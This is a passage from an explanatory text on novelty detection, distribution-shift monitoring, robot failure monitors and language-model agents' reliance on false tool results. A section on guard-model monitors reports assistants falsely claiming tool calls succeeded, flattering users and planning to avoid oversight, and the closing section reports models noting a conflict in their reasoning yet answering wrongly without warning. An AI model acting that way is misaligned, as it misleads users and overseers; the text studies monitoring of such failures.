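Li and colleagues' main argument is that a classifier trained only on familiar classes can't be expected to recognise unfamiliar inputs, however engineers score them, because it is trained only to separate its own classes. Their last section gives the example of a car that keeps encountering new situations. Confidence measures how unsure the network is about which known label to assign, and feature distance measures how unusual its internal values are, but neither measures whether the input came from outside the training distribution.

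In one test, a network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks was given pictures of dogs. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance, because their features almost completely overlapped with those of cats, which the network had never been trained to tell apart from dogs. Confidence scores can also wrongly flag familiar pictures that are ambiguous. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects but have one official label, so a network may be unsure about them even though they come from the training distribution. Confidence scores separated these photographs from ones outside that distribution with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

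Li and colleagues tested how much better a feature-based score could be by training a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and foreign pictures. A real gate wouldn't have the foreign pictures to train on. Even this classifier made mistakes on hard test sets. Its AUROC was still more than 0.05 below a perfect 1 with features from the largest network, which was pretrained on internet-scale data, and no score based on those features could close that gap. Keeping only the most useful features improved the Mahalanobis score by more than 10 points on average, but the useful features differed between foreign datasets.

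Common fixes had similar limits. Training a network to be unsure about a sample of foreign images improved detection on most of their tests, but reduced its accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by over 10%. Adding an "other" class worked for inputs that resembled its examples. A network with cups and skyscrapers in that class could recognise bottles and cans as foreign, but not hamsters and mice. Methods that estimate uncertainty in the network's weights got worse at detection as the amount of familiar training data grew, because more data makes the weights more certain.

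Unfamiliarity is only a rough guide to error. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) therefore argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that very good novelty detection can give a false impression of safety, and that engineers should judge a gate by how many wrong predictions it discards. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic sign that a car's network failed to learn because of how engineers set up the training. Comparing the sign with the training data would reveal nothing unusual.

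Which methods score well also depends on the measure. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2024) found that complex novelty detectors were no better than the simple softmax score at detecting the network's failures.

Defenders of novelty detection reply that researchers have been testing it on the wrong task. *OOD Detectors Are Best Used Runtime Verifiers, Not Semantic Shift Classifiers* argues that the detectors should look for subtle changes that reduce accuracy, such as a change in image quality, rather than new kinds of object. The argument is that a network can predict reliably only where it had training data, and novelty scores measure how well the training data supports an input. In a case study of software that outlines polyps in medical images, using a detector this way reduced the expected cost per patient by more than 40%.

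The reply accepts part of the objection, since it drops new classes as the main test. Whether a gate should reject unfamiliar inputs also depends on how bad an error is compared with a rejection. Under Chow's rule with a threshold of 0.95, a gate should reject a group of unfamiliar inputs that the network gets right 70% of the time, even though most of the rejected answers are correct. If an error is only twice as bad as a rejection, the threshold is 0.5 and the gate should accept them.

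Detectors may also be more useful for estimating average accuracy than for judging single inputs. *Probabilistic Runtime Verification, Evaluation and Risk Assessment of Visual Deep Learning Systems* (2025) uses a detector's output to estimate a network's accuracy over a period of time. The average errors of these estimates on five benchmarks were between 2 and 10 percentage points.

### Tests on runway images

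In the runway experiment by Dario and colleagues, the network misread 20.2% of the uncorrupted test images, so it would also misread about 20.2% of images rejected at random. It misread 21.5% of the images that the image gate rejected and 22.4% of those that the position gate rejected, so neither gate was much better than chance at picking out errors in ordinary conditions. The network gate did better, at 37.7%. It stores the ranges of internal values that occurred when the network read training images correctly, and rejects images that produce values outside those ranges. Fitting it only to correct readings probably helped.

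With all three gates, the system accepted 59% of the images and had an error rate of 17.7% on them (the selective risk), a reduction of only 2.5 points. The network gate alone accepted 89% of the images, with a selective risk of 18.1%.

Under Chow's costs, using all three gates is better than both using none and rejecting every image only if an error is between about 4.2 and 5.6 times as bad as a rejection. Below that range it is better to use no gates, and above it to reject every image. The error rate is high partly because a predicted outline counted as correct only if it overlapped the true runway by at least 70%, but gates like these can't make a network that is wrong a fifth of the time fit for landing aircraft.

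The fog results show most clearly that the network can read unfamiliar images correctly. Under the heaviest simulated fog, it still read about 71% of the images correctly. The image gate rejected 95% of them, and seven in ten of those rejections were images that the network had read correctly. Under the heaviest brightening, the network misread 60.5% of the images. The image gate rejected every image, while the network gate caught only a third of the errors. Dario and colleagues consider the image gate's false rejections acceptable because such corruptions are rare. That reasoning holds for a noisy camera but less well for an airport with frequent fog.

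*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* proposes a more specific test, in which a landing system would discard a prediction if the internal features its network relies on are missing.

### Input monitors for driving

A gate can take its features from a different network than the one it protects. Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, used vision foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on varied images, sometimes paired with text. These models' features aren't limited to what separates the driving network's own classes, which avoids one of the problems Li and colleagues described. Engineers also don't need access to the driving network's internals.

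The researchers fitted novelty scores to the features of Cityscapes, a set of street scenes mostly from German cities, and tested them on pictures with unexpected obstacles on the road. With a normalizing flow fitted to features from a model called Grounding DINO, the gate falsely accepted 16% of these pictures at a 5% false-reject rate. It did much worse with scores based on the output of an ordinary driving network, accepting 97% with energy and 88% with entropy, two measures of uncertainty. With the best of the older methods, which uses the network's gradients, it accepted 43%.

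The choice of score mattered as much as the features. The flow accepted 2% of pictures with artificially inserted objects, while a simpler score, based on the angle between the same features and their average, accepted 82%.

Weather was easier to detect when it was severe. The flow falsely accepted 36% of the pictures with light fog but none with dense artificial fog, and 35% of those with real rain but none with artificial rain on the lens. The older gradient method did almost as well on dense fog and artificial rain, falsely accepting 6% and 0%, so foundation models had their clearest advantage on unfamiliar objects. The benchmark tested many combinations of model and score and highlighted the best, so an engineer who had to choose one before seeing the results might do worse.

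Keser and colleagues also measured whether rejecting unfamiliar pictures improved results. They tested driving networks trained on Cityscapes on pictures of streets in India, where each network had to label every pixel. For one network, the average overlap between predicted and true regions was 43.6% on all the pictures and 49.4% on the most familiar quarter, so the pictures scored as familiar were easier for the network. But the gate had to reject three quarters of the input to gain about six points, and a car can't ignore that much of what its camera records. The measurements support using the score to decide when to slow down or hand over control more than using it to discard frames.

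### Novelty scores for language models

Most novelty scores for images assume a classifier with a fixed list of classes. As *AP-OOD* (2026) points out, a language model generates text one token at a time and usually has no such list. A model trained to summarize news may receive a cooking recipe and produce a fluent summary of it. Developers can instead compute a novelty score from the model's internal features or from its perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under the model. If the model gives each token a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4.

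Averaging over a long text can hide a small but important part. Suppose a conversation has 200 tokens, of which 190 have a probability of 0.5 and 10 have a probability of 0.001. The perplexity is about 2.7, compared with 2 if every token had a probability of 0.5. A harmless conversation in a slightly unusual style could easily score as high. *AP-OOD* tries to avoid this problem by learning how to combine the features of individual tokens instead of simply averaging them.

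Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, tested whether novelty scores help monitors catch unforeseen misbehaviour by AI assistants. Their starting point was a guard model, a language model trained to classify conversations as safe or unsafe. They deliberately left seven kinds of failure out of its training data, including extreme flattery, plans to avoid oversight, and false claims that a tool had worked. They then added a novelty score to the guard model's score:

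S = S_guard + λ S_novelty

They chose the largest λ that didn't reduce the detection of familiar unsafe conversations, and set the limit so that the monitor flagged 1% of familiar safe ones.

The guard model alone caught 38.8% of the new failures on average. Adding the Mahalanobis distance raised this to 44.8%, and adding perplexity as well raised it to 45.7%. An ensemble of five guard models caught only 37.1%, because the models rarely disagreed. In another family of models, the best combination built on a 1.5-billion-parameter model matched or beat a guard model about 20 times larger. The novelty score therefore improves detection with little extra compute, though the combined monitor still missed more than half the failures.

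Results varied widely around these averages. Using both scores raised detection of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, from 46.3% to 70.0%. For conversations in which the assistant pretended that a missing tool existed or that a failed call had succeeded, detection rose only from 0.6% to 0.7%. These conversations contained few unusual tokens, so their perplexity was close to normal. The same gate would probably help little if the sales agent told its manager that a failed database query had worked.

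The 1% false-reject rate also applied only to familiar conversations. When Feng and colleagues translated safe conversations into Swahili, the guard model flagged none of them, but the version with the Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4%. Perplexity flagged 10.9%. Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data behind the Mahalanobis score cut its rate to 7.6%, and it still caught as many failures as before. This repair is easy once someone has noticed the false rejects and confirmed that the conversations are harmless.

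## Detecting covariate shift in a stream of observations

A gate that scores inputs one at a time can accept nearly all of them while the distribution of the stream changes. Suppose the drone's software subtracts the lidar height from the barometer height at every reading. In ordinary conditions the difference follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 m, and a gate that rejects differences of more than 3 m in either direction rejects 0.27% of them. If the mean moves to 0.5 m, the gate rejects 0.64%, so it will probably reject none of the next 60 readings.

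The average of the same 60 readings is enough to reveal the change. For a two-sided test that gives a false alarm 1% of the time and detects the new mean 90% of the time, the number of independent readings is

n = [(2.58 + 1.28) / 0.5]² ≈ 60

where 2.58 and 1.28 are the points of the normal distribution that correspond to those two rates, and 0.5 is the shift in standard deviations. Software that only counted the gate's rejections would need about 4,000 readings to do as well.

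The formula assumes that engineers know the old mean and standard deviation and that the readings are independent, which readings a tenth of a second apart rarely are. If each reading has a correlation of 0.9 with the one before it, the drone needs about 1,140 readings, or almost two minutes of flight, to estimate the mean as precisely as it could from 60 independent readings. A test of the mean is also poor at detecting other changes, such as a wider spread around the same mean.

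### Comparing old data with new

A two-sample test compares old data with new data and computes a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if nothing has changed.

For a single feature, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses cumulative shares. Let F_old(z) be the share of old values at or below z, and F_new(z) the same share for new values. The test finds the largest gap:

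D = max over z of |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|

If 30% of last month's orders were for $20 or less and 55% of this month's are, D is at least 0.25. The test responds to changes in spread and shape as well as in the mean, and it doesn't assume a normal distribution.

Monitoring 32 features requires 32 of these tests. If each has a 5% false-alarm rate and the features are independent, at least one will give a false alarm 81% of the time. The Bonferroni correction divides the allowed rate by the number of tests, so a feature triggers an alarm only if its p-value is below 0.05/32, or about 0.0016. With 100 new readings and a very large old sample, this raises the gap needed for an alarm from about 0.14 to 0.19. A shift of half a standard deviation produces a true gap of about 0.20. The uncorrected test would usually detect this shift, but the corrected test would detect it only somewhat more than half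 the time.

Testing each feature separately misses changes in how features vary together. For example, a drone's motor power normally rises with its climb rate. Suppose a fault flips the sign of the measured climb rate. If the drone climbs as often and as fast as it descends, each feature keeps its old distribution, but the measured climb rate now falls as motor power rises.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can catch this because it compares whole inputs. It uses a similarity function, called a kernel, such as

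k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / σ)

which is 1 for identical inputs and close to 0 for distant ones, with σ setting the scale. Then

MMD² = mean k(old, old) + mean k(new, new) − 2 × mean k(old, new)

If the average similarity is 0.6 within each sample and 0.4 between them, MMD² is 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.8 = 0.4. If both samples come from the same distribution, the three averages are about equal and MMD² is near 0. To find out whether 0.4 is unusual, the software pools the inputs, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and computes MMD² again. If 4 of 999 random splits give an MMD² of at least 0.4, the p-value is 5/1,000.

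Engineers can also train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, using half of each sample for training and half for testing. If the distribution of inputs hasn't changed, the classifier can do no better than chance. On 100 test inputs, 61 correct answers are enough to raise an alarm at the 5% level. The classifier also ranks inputs by how clearly they belong to the new data, so engineers can inspect the most typical new inputs.

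### Tests on altered images

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared these methods on two sets of small images, MNIST's handwritten digits and CIFAR-10's photographs. They added noise, rotated and moved the images, removed examples of one class or made adversarial changes. They varied the strength of most changes and the share of images affected, and gave each test between 10 and 10,000 images.

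Tests work badly on thousands of pixel values, so the researchers also tried reducing each image to a short list of numbers. One option was the list of probabilities that an ordinary image classifier assigned to its ten classes. Another was the output of an untrained autoencoder, a network that compresses images. At a 5% significance level, the tests detected these shares of the shifts:

| Method | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
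|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov on raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov on class probabilities | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| MMD on compressed images | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Old-versus-new classifier | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

Testing the class probabilities worked best overall, and a deployed classifier already computes them. The old-versus-new classifier did badly on small samples because it had very little data to learn from.

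Detection rates varied widely around these averages. When the new data contained only one class and some of the images were also rotated or moved, 20 images were always enough to detect the shift. The best method detected the removal of examples from one class 7% of the time with 100 images and 70% with 10,000. It detected faint noise only 10% of the time, even with 10,000 images. With 100 images, the detection rate fell from 64% when all of them were altered to 25% when a tenth were. A gradual change of season would therefore be hard to detect at first.

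Any method that reduces each input to a short list can miss a shift, because different images may produce the same list. Rabanser and colleagues thought this unlikely to happen by accident, but they did not offer their method as a defence against attackers.

A classifier's final probabilities also discard much of what its earlier layers compute. *MAGDiff* (Arnal, Hensel and colleagues, 2024) therefore multiplies each connection's weight in an earlier layer by its input, and measures how far the resulting matrix is from the average matrix for each class. Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on these distances detected covariate shift better than tests on the class probabilities, often by a wide margin. They showed no such gain for label shift, where the final probabilities already contain most of the useful information.

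### Shifts that do no harm

Rabanser and colleagues detected a shift between MNIST's official training and test images, which should come from the same distribution. The training sixes lean slightly to the right, while the test sixes are more open and centred. The difference is statistically clear but has little effect on accuracy. In another dataset, they detected a shift in photographs of objects taken from new angles, but the classifier was as accurate on these as before.

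A shift can even move inputs toward easier cases. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If the share of young adults among the patients rises, the inputs shift toward a group that is common in the training data and whose risk is easier to predict. But the model may fail if the hospital starts admitting patients much older than any in the training data.

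To judge whether a shift is harmful, Rabanser and colleagues suggest taking the classifier trained to tell old data from new and picking the inputs it most confidently labels as new. A person then labels those inputs with the correct answers, and the engineers compare them with the model's answers. This needs far fewer labels than checking the whole stream. But the selected inputs are the ones least like the old data, so the result may overstate the damage if most of the stream is still ordinary.

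*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) presents Detectron, a method for detecting potentially harmful shift without labels for the new data. Detectron trains a second classifier, g, to match the original classifier, f, on old data but give different predictions on new data. If the old data determines the right answers for the new inputs, g can't differ from f on them without also doing worse on the old data. If g can easily differ from f on the new inputs while still matching it on the old data, the old data did not determine those answers, and f may be wrong.

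The training minimises

Σ over old inputs of ℓ(g(x), y) + λ Σ over new inputs of d(g(x), f(x))

where ℓ is the usual classification loss and d is small when g spreads its probability over every class except the one f chose. With N classes,

d = −[1/(N − 1)] × Σ over c ≠ f(x) of log g_c(x)

Ginsberg and colleagues set λ to 1/(m + 1) for m new inputs. With 50 new inputs, λ is 1/51, so disagreeing with f on all 50 counts slightly less than classifying one more old example correctly. They train up to five such classifiers in turn, each on the new inputs where the earlier ones agree with f.

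A flexible network can learn to disagree with f on a few inputs of any kind, so the raw disagreement rate is weak evidence of a shift. Detectron therefore repeats the procedure 100 times on fresh samples of old data and raises an alarm only if the new data produces more disagreement than 95% of those runs. With just 10 images of tissue from a different hospital, it detected the shift in 97% of trials, compared with 42% for the best competing method. On heart-disease records from other hospitals, a variant that measures the uncertainty of the combined predictions detected the shift in 45% of trials with 10 patients, compared with 15% for the best alternative. The advantage was small on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of photographs that closely resembles CIFAR-10, where the detection rates with 10 images were 37% and 33%.

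These results make Detectron attractive when new data is scarce, but it has to train new models for every check and keep the old training data available. It can also miss a harmful shift if the model class is too simple, because all the models that fit the old data may then give the same wrong answers on the new data.

*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) introduces D3M, a method that avoids the retraining. D3M learns a probability distribution over the outputs of the network's last layer. During use, it draws many sets of predictions from this distribution and records the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the network's average prediction. It raises an alarm if that rate is high compared with the rates on old data.

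With 10 samples, D3M caught 89% of the tissue shifts and 38% of the heart-disease shifts. The comparison with Detectron is too favourable to D3M, which ran at a 10% significance level while Detectron ran at 5%. The table also leaves out Detectron's stronger variant. D3M's results varied a lot between runs. With 20 heart patients, its detection rate averaged 25%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. In a more encouraging test on hospital records, D3M gave few alarms over several years in which a mortality model's accuracy hardly changed, and raised alarms when the researchers applied a model trained on adults under 53 to older patients.

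### Checking continuously without false alarms

All these tests assume a single sample, tested once, but an agent's monitor runs for as long as the agent does. A monitor that tests a separate batch each day at the 5% level has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in a month with no shift.

Engineers can divide a 5% false-alarm allowance among the tests. One scheme gives test i a share of 6/(π²i²), which allows the first test a false-alarm rate of 3% and the tenth only 0.03%. The total stays within 5% however long monitoring lasts, but later tests need very strong evidence to raise an alarm. If each test reuses the earlier data, the correction is also stricter than necessary, because it ignores the overlap.

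Sequential tests accumulate evidence instead, which is easiest to understand as betting. Suppose half of the old readings lie above some value. A monitor starts with an imaginary $1 and, before each new reading, bets 20% of its money that the reading will be above that value. Its money is multiplied by 1.2 when it wins and by 0.8 when it loses. If nothing has changed, the average factor is 1, so an alarm set to go off at $100 has at most a 1% chance of ever doing so, however long the monitor runs.

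If the readings rise by half a standard deviation, 69% of them are above the old midpoint. On a typical run, the money then grows by about 5.9% per reading and reaches $100 after about 80 readings. The one-time test at the start of this section needed 60, so being able to check after every reading takes only about 20 more.

That bet detects any rise in the readings, harmful or not. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, apply the same kind of reasoning to the model's errors. They compute an upper bound U on the old error rate, and after each new labelled example they update a lower bound L_t on the current one. The alarm goes off when

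L_t > U + ε

where ε is the increase the operator will tolerate. For example, if a network got 10% of 1,000 old images wrong, U might be 12.5%. With a tolerance of 5 points, the lower bound has to pass 17.5%. If U has a 2.5% chance of being too low and L_t has a 2.5% chance of ever being too high, the probability of ever giving a false alarm is at most 5%.

Podkopaev and Ramdas tested this on a network that reads handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10 points. Of the three distortions, moving the digit within the image looked the mildest to a person, yet it was the only one that consistently set off the alarm. In a separate test with photographs, only the heaviest of three levels of fog did consistent harm. A detector of input changes would have had no basis for telling which of these changes were harmful.

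When conditions keep changing, the method tracks the average error since monitoring began, so it reacts slowly after a long good period. If a model makes errors on 10% of its first 900 inputs and 30% thereafter, the average reaches 15% only after another 300 inputs. Starting a new test at every step avoids this delay, but the monitor will then eventually give false alarms. These are guaranteed only to be at least 1/δ steps apart on average, where δ is the false-alarm rate of each test. At ten readings a second and δ = 1%, there could be a false alarm every ten seconds on average.

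The method also needs correct answers, though they can arrive late. A drone gets one for its height estimate each time it lands. The sales agent may have to wait until the accountants close the month.

WATCH also uses labels, and runs two betting tests to separate kinds of shift. One examines only the inputs, and the other the model's errors after adjusting for a moderate change in the inputs. If only the error test raises an alarm, that points to a change in the relation between inputs and answers. If both do, the new inputs may lie too far outside the old data for the adjustment to work.

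### Monitoring with few labels or none

Concept shift leaves the distribution of inputs unchanged, so no monitor can detect it without labels. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) simulated such shifts and found that none of its label-free measures changed. Methods that work without labels therefore have to assume something about how errors arise.

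*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) trains a second model to predict where the first will make large errors. It then tracks the share of new inputs that the second model marks as risky and applies a sequential test to that share. The false-alarm guarantee holds only if inputs wrongly marked as risky don't become more common than they were in the old data.

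The second model doesn't have to be accurate, as long as it ranks most of the bad cases above the good ones. On simulated shifts in four tabular datasets, the method caught 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. On real differences between US states and years in census data, it caught only 48% of harmful shifts, but just 2% of its alarms were false. An operator could reasonably act on such an alarm, but the absence of one doesn't prove that the model is working.

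A few labels remove the need for that assumption. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, have another model supply artificial labels for most inputs and use a small number of true labels to correct its bias. In its simplest form, the estimate is

error = artificial error on unlabelled inputs + (true error − artificial error) on labelled inputs

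Suppose the error rate estimated from artificial labels is 12% on the unlabelled inputs and 13% on the labelled ones, but the true rate on the labelled inputs is 18%. The corrected estimate is 12% + (18% − 13%) = 17%. The correction works on average even if the artificial labels are poor, but good ones reduce the random variation and allow an earlier alarm.

Zhang and colleagues tested their method on images that gradually became noisier, with one labelled and 15 unlabelled images per step. The true error passed the limit at step 600. Their method gave an alarm at about step 760, a monitor that used only the labelled images did so at about step 800, and one that used no labels never did. In a test with a language model that began receiving questions it couldn't answer, the error passed the limit at step 280. Their method gave an alarm at about step 500, and the monitor that used only labelled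 data did so at about step 530. The artificial labels shortened the delay, but most of it remained, even though the researchers allowed a fairly high overall false-alarm rate of 25% in most experiments.

Operators can also choose which inputs to label. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) follows gradual shifts by matching each new batch of inputs to the previous one, so the original labels carry forward. It estimates the uncertainty of the result and requests true labels when it grows.

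### Reweighting old examples

If p(x) has changed but p(y|x) hasn't, engineers can estimate a model's new error rate from old labelled data. Let r(x) be the average error at input x. The new error rate is

Σ p_new(x) r(x) = Σ p_old(x) × [p_new(x) / p_old(x)] × r(x)

The right-hand side is an average over the old data, with each example weighted by the ratio in brackets. This ratio is called an importance weight, and it is the same w(x) as in the previous section's conformal intervals.

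Suppose the drone's network has 1,000 labelled frames from last year, 990 of grass and 10 of snow. It got 20 of the grass frames and 4 of the snow frames wrong, an error rate of 2.4%. In winter, half of all frames show snow. Each snow frame then has a weight of 0.5/0.01 = 50, and each grass frame 0.5/0.99 ≈ 0.505. The weighted error rate is

(4 × 50 + 20 × 0.505) / 1,000 ≈ 21%

This is much closer to what the drone will experience, but it depends heavily on ten frames. One more error in the snow would raise it by 5 points. A common measure of the loss of information is the effective sample size:

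n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw² = 1,000² / 25,252 ≈ 40

The 1,000 weighted frames are worth about as much as 40 ordinary ones.

Like the conformal intervals, the estimate needs some snow in the old data, and engineers cannot tell from the result whether there was any. Without snow, every available frame shows grass and has a weight of 0.5. If the error rate on grass is 2%, the weighted estimate is 1%, or 2% if the software rescales the weights to average 1. Podkopaev and Ramdas note that the statistical guarantees for models trained with importance weights typically become empty when the old data does not cover the new. Engineers should look for new inputs with no close match in the old data before relying on a weighted estimate.

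Engineers can estimate the weights by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If they train it on equal numbers of each, and it gives an input a probability c of being new, that input's weight is c/(1 − c). The weight is 49 at c = 0.98 and 99 at c = 0.99, so an error of 0.01 in c can roughly double an input's influence.

### Shift that the agent causes

The weather, customers or a sensor can change an agent's inputs, and so can the agent's own actions. In imitation learning, engineers train an agent on recordings of an expert. Suppose a drone learns to land from flights by skilled pilots, who nearly always stay above the centre of the pad. If the drone makes a small mistake and drifts a metre to the side, its camera shows a view that hardly appears in the recordings. This makes another mistake more likely, which takes the drone further from the centre. The views have changed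 but the right action for each view hasn't, so this is covariate shift.

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analysed the problem in 2010. Let ε be the chance of a mistake at each step while the agent is still in situations the expert would visit, and let T be the number of steps. In the worst case, the agent never recovers from its first mistake and gets every later step wrong. A first mistake at step t then costs T − t + 1 steps, so the expected number of bad steps is at most

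ε × [T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = εT(T + 1)/2

which grows with the square of the task's length. With ε = 0.1%, an agent that always recovered at once would make 0.1 mistakes on average in 100 steps and 0.2 in 200. One that never recovered would have about 4.9 bad steps in 100 and 19 in 200. Real agents usually fall somewhere in between.

More recordings of perfect flights help less than one might expect, because they still rarely show a drone in the wrong place. Ross and Bagnell, with Geoffrey Gordon, proposed a remedy in 2011 called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

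1. Train the agent on the expert's recordings.
2. Let the agent act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what the right action would have been in each of them.
4. Add these answers to the training data, retrain the agent and repeat.

The drone then learns how to return to the pad from a metre away. If the expert can recover from any single mistake with limited harm, the total harm from the agent's mistakes grows roughly in proportion to T instead of T². But an imperfect agent has to act during training, which for a drone means using a simulator or a safety pilot. The expert also has to label many situations, often without being able to feel how the aircraft responds. And DAgger covers only the conditions in which the agent practised, so a drone that trained in summer may still fail in snow.

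### Detecting failure while a robot is acting

Since training can't cover every situation, some robots have a monitor that checks for signs of failure during a task. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) defines the monitor's job as a yes-or-no decision at each step, based on all the observations and actions so far. The monitor can therefore use evidence that no single camera frame contains, such as a gripper that has closed and lifted without the object.

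Failures are rare and varied, so engineers often set the alarm limit from successful runs alone. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) scores the most recent observations and actions by how far they depart from normal successful behaviour. A run gives the monitor many chances for a false alarm, so it makes sense to calibrate on whole runs by applying conformal prediction to each run's peak score. If the limit is the 95th smallest peak score from 99 successful runs, a new successful run under the same conditions has about a 5% chance of ever exceeding it. This calibration does not limit how many failures the monitor misses.

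Different failures also show up in different ways. The Sentinel monitor in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) uses a statistical test to detect when a robot's plans conflict from one moment to the next, which could make it swerve into an obstacle. A robot that smoothly does the wrong thing, or does nothing, passes that test, so Sentinel also shows video of the task to a vision-language model and asks whether the robot is making progress.

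Covariate shift also affects these monitors. *SAFECAST* (2026) points out that engineers generally set the limits under the original conditions, but robots then work in different ones. If a warehouse is darker than the laboratory, even successful runs may score above the old limit. *SAFECAST* studies whether training and calibrating the monitor with deliberately altered examples makes it more reliable after such a change. A simpler precaution is to record new successful runs in the warehouse and recalibrate, if someone can closely supervise the robot during those runs.

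## Whether language-model agents notice wrong tool results

Neither a schema nor a shift detector can catch a single false number that looks ordinary. Suppose a tool reports that a store took $14,000 last month when it took $10,000. The figure has the right type and lies in the usual range. If the software has no second source to compare it with, the only remaining safeguard is the language model's own judgement about whether to check the figure or put it in the report.

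Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, measured how often six models treat a bad tool result as a problem. The agents worked through 24 multi-step tasks, such as booking travel and trading shares, with at most one planted fault per run. In some runs the tool returned an explicit error, such as a timeout. In others the call succeeded, but a number was 20% to 60% off or a list lacked an item. The agents noticed 91.3% of the explicit errors and 58.8% of the wrong values. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of the runs with no planted fault. Some of those reports were justified because the simulated services produced a few errors of their own.

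At these rates, the agents' flags would make a poor quality gate. If 10 of 1,000 tool results were wrong, the agents would flag about 6 of them and 265 of the 990 correct results, so only about 1 flag in 46 would be justified. Asking the agent in the prompt to check each result did not improve detection.

Some errors also can't be spotted from the result alone. In one task from *When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026), the agent has to find the store with the highest revenue, and the tool returns the right amount, $450,000, with the wrong store's name. The source table is still correct, so the agent could find the mistake by checking the rows. Tao and Yin ran 118 such tasks on a GPT model in three agent frameworks. Planting a false result lowered the success rate from 92–99% to 59–67%.

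Running the task again and using the second answer recovered part of the loss, because only the first result was false. An instruction to verify therefore deserves credit only if it recovers more than a plain second attempt does. When Tao and Yin corrupted later results too, some agents checked the first result, got more false data and still gave the wrong answer.

### Adoption and override rates

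Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested 14 models with three tools. They started from correct results and changed only the part that mattered for the answer:

- **Web search.** The agents answered 418 factual questions, and another model rewrote the search results to support a wrong answer. A plausible error named Olaf Scholz, a former German chancellor, as the current one. Less plausible errors named "11" or an invented person.
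- **Summaries.** The agents asked a second language model to summarise documents. The researchers replaced a main claim in each summary with a false one, or added a false claim.
- **Running code.** The agents solved arithmetic problems by running programs. The researchers multiplied or divided every number in the output by a fixed factor, between 1.01 and 2 for the plausible errors, and reversed the sign in half of the problems.

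The adoption rate is the share of runs with a false tool result in which the agent's final answer contains the false content. The override rate is the same share, counting only questions that the model answers correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts. For example, if a tool delivers false answers to 100 questions and the agent repeats 60 of them, the adoption rate is 60%. If the model meets the two-of-three threshold on 50 of those questions and the agent gives the false answer to 20 of the 50, the override rate is 40%.

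The averages for plausible errors were:

| Tool | Correct without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Summaries | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Running code | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The models adopted implausible errors less often, so they do screen tool results to some extent. They adopted 12.6% of the unrelated search answers, such as "11", and 36.9% of the invented ones. In the code tests, they adopted 56.3% of the plausible errors that kept the right sign but only 14.7% of those that reversed it. The adoption rate for code ranged from 4.9% for Muse Glimmer-30B to 60.4% for GPT-5.4-nano, so a developer should measure the rate for the model in use instead of relying on the average.

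Most of the 14 models were small or mid-sized, so Yang and colleagues also gave 90 of the search questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. These four adopted 49% to 59% of the plausible errors and had override rates of 33% to 40%. They did only moderately better than most of the 14, despite being well ahead of them in general ability. The samples are small (the 95% interval for Sonnet 5's override rate runs from 14% to 55%), and stronger models have come out since.

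Errors also combine when a task needs several tools. In one test, six models had to look up a fact and then use it in a calculation. They answered over 98% of the questions correctly when the tool results were correct, and 20% to 26% when both tools returned false results.

### Doubting a result and passing it on

An agent that can't tell whether a result is right can still warn the user. In the search and code tests, only 4.2% of the answers that adopted false content included a warning. Muse Glimmer-30B wrote most of the warnings, and the rate was 1.5% when that model was excluded.

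Models sometimes doubt a tool result without warning the user. Two of the Qwen models make their full reasoning available. In the runs where they adopted a plausible but wrong code result, their reasoning mentioned a conflict 88% and 96% of the time. The first model warned the user in none of its 355 runs, and the second in 12 of 173. The conflict figures overstate how often the models suspected the tool, because they include remarks about rounding and formatting. But in 73% and 64% of the runs, the model wrote the correct value in its reasoning and then answered with the wrong one.

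Yang and colleagues had only summaries of the GPT and Gemini models' reasoning. The GPT summaries mentioned a conflict in 4% to 15% of such runs. The models may have had fewer doubts, or the summaries may have left them out.

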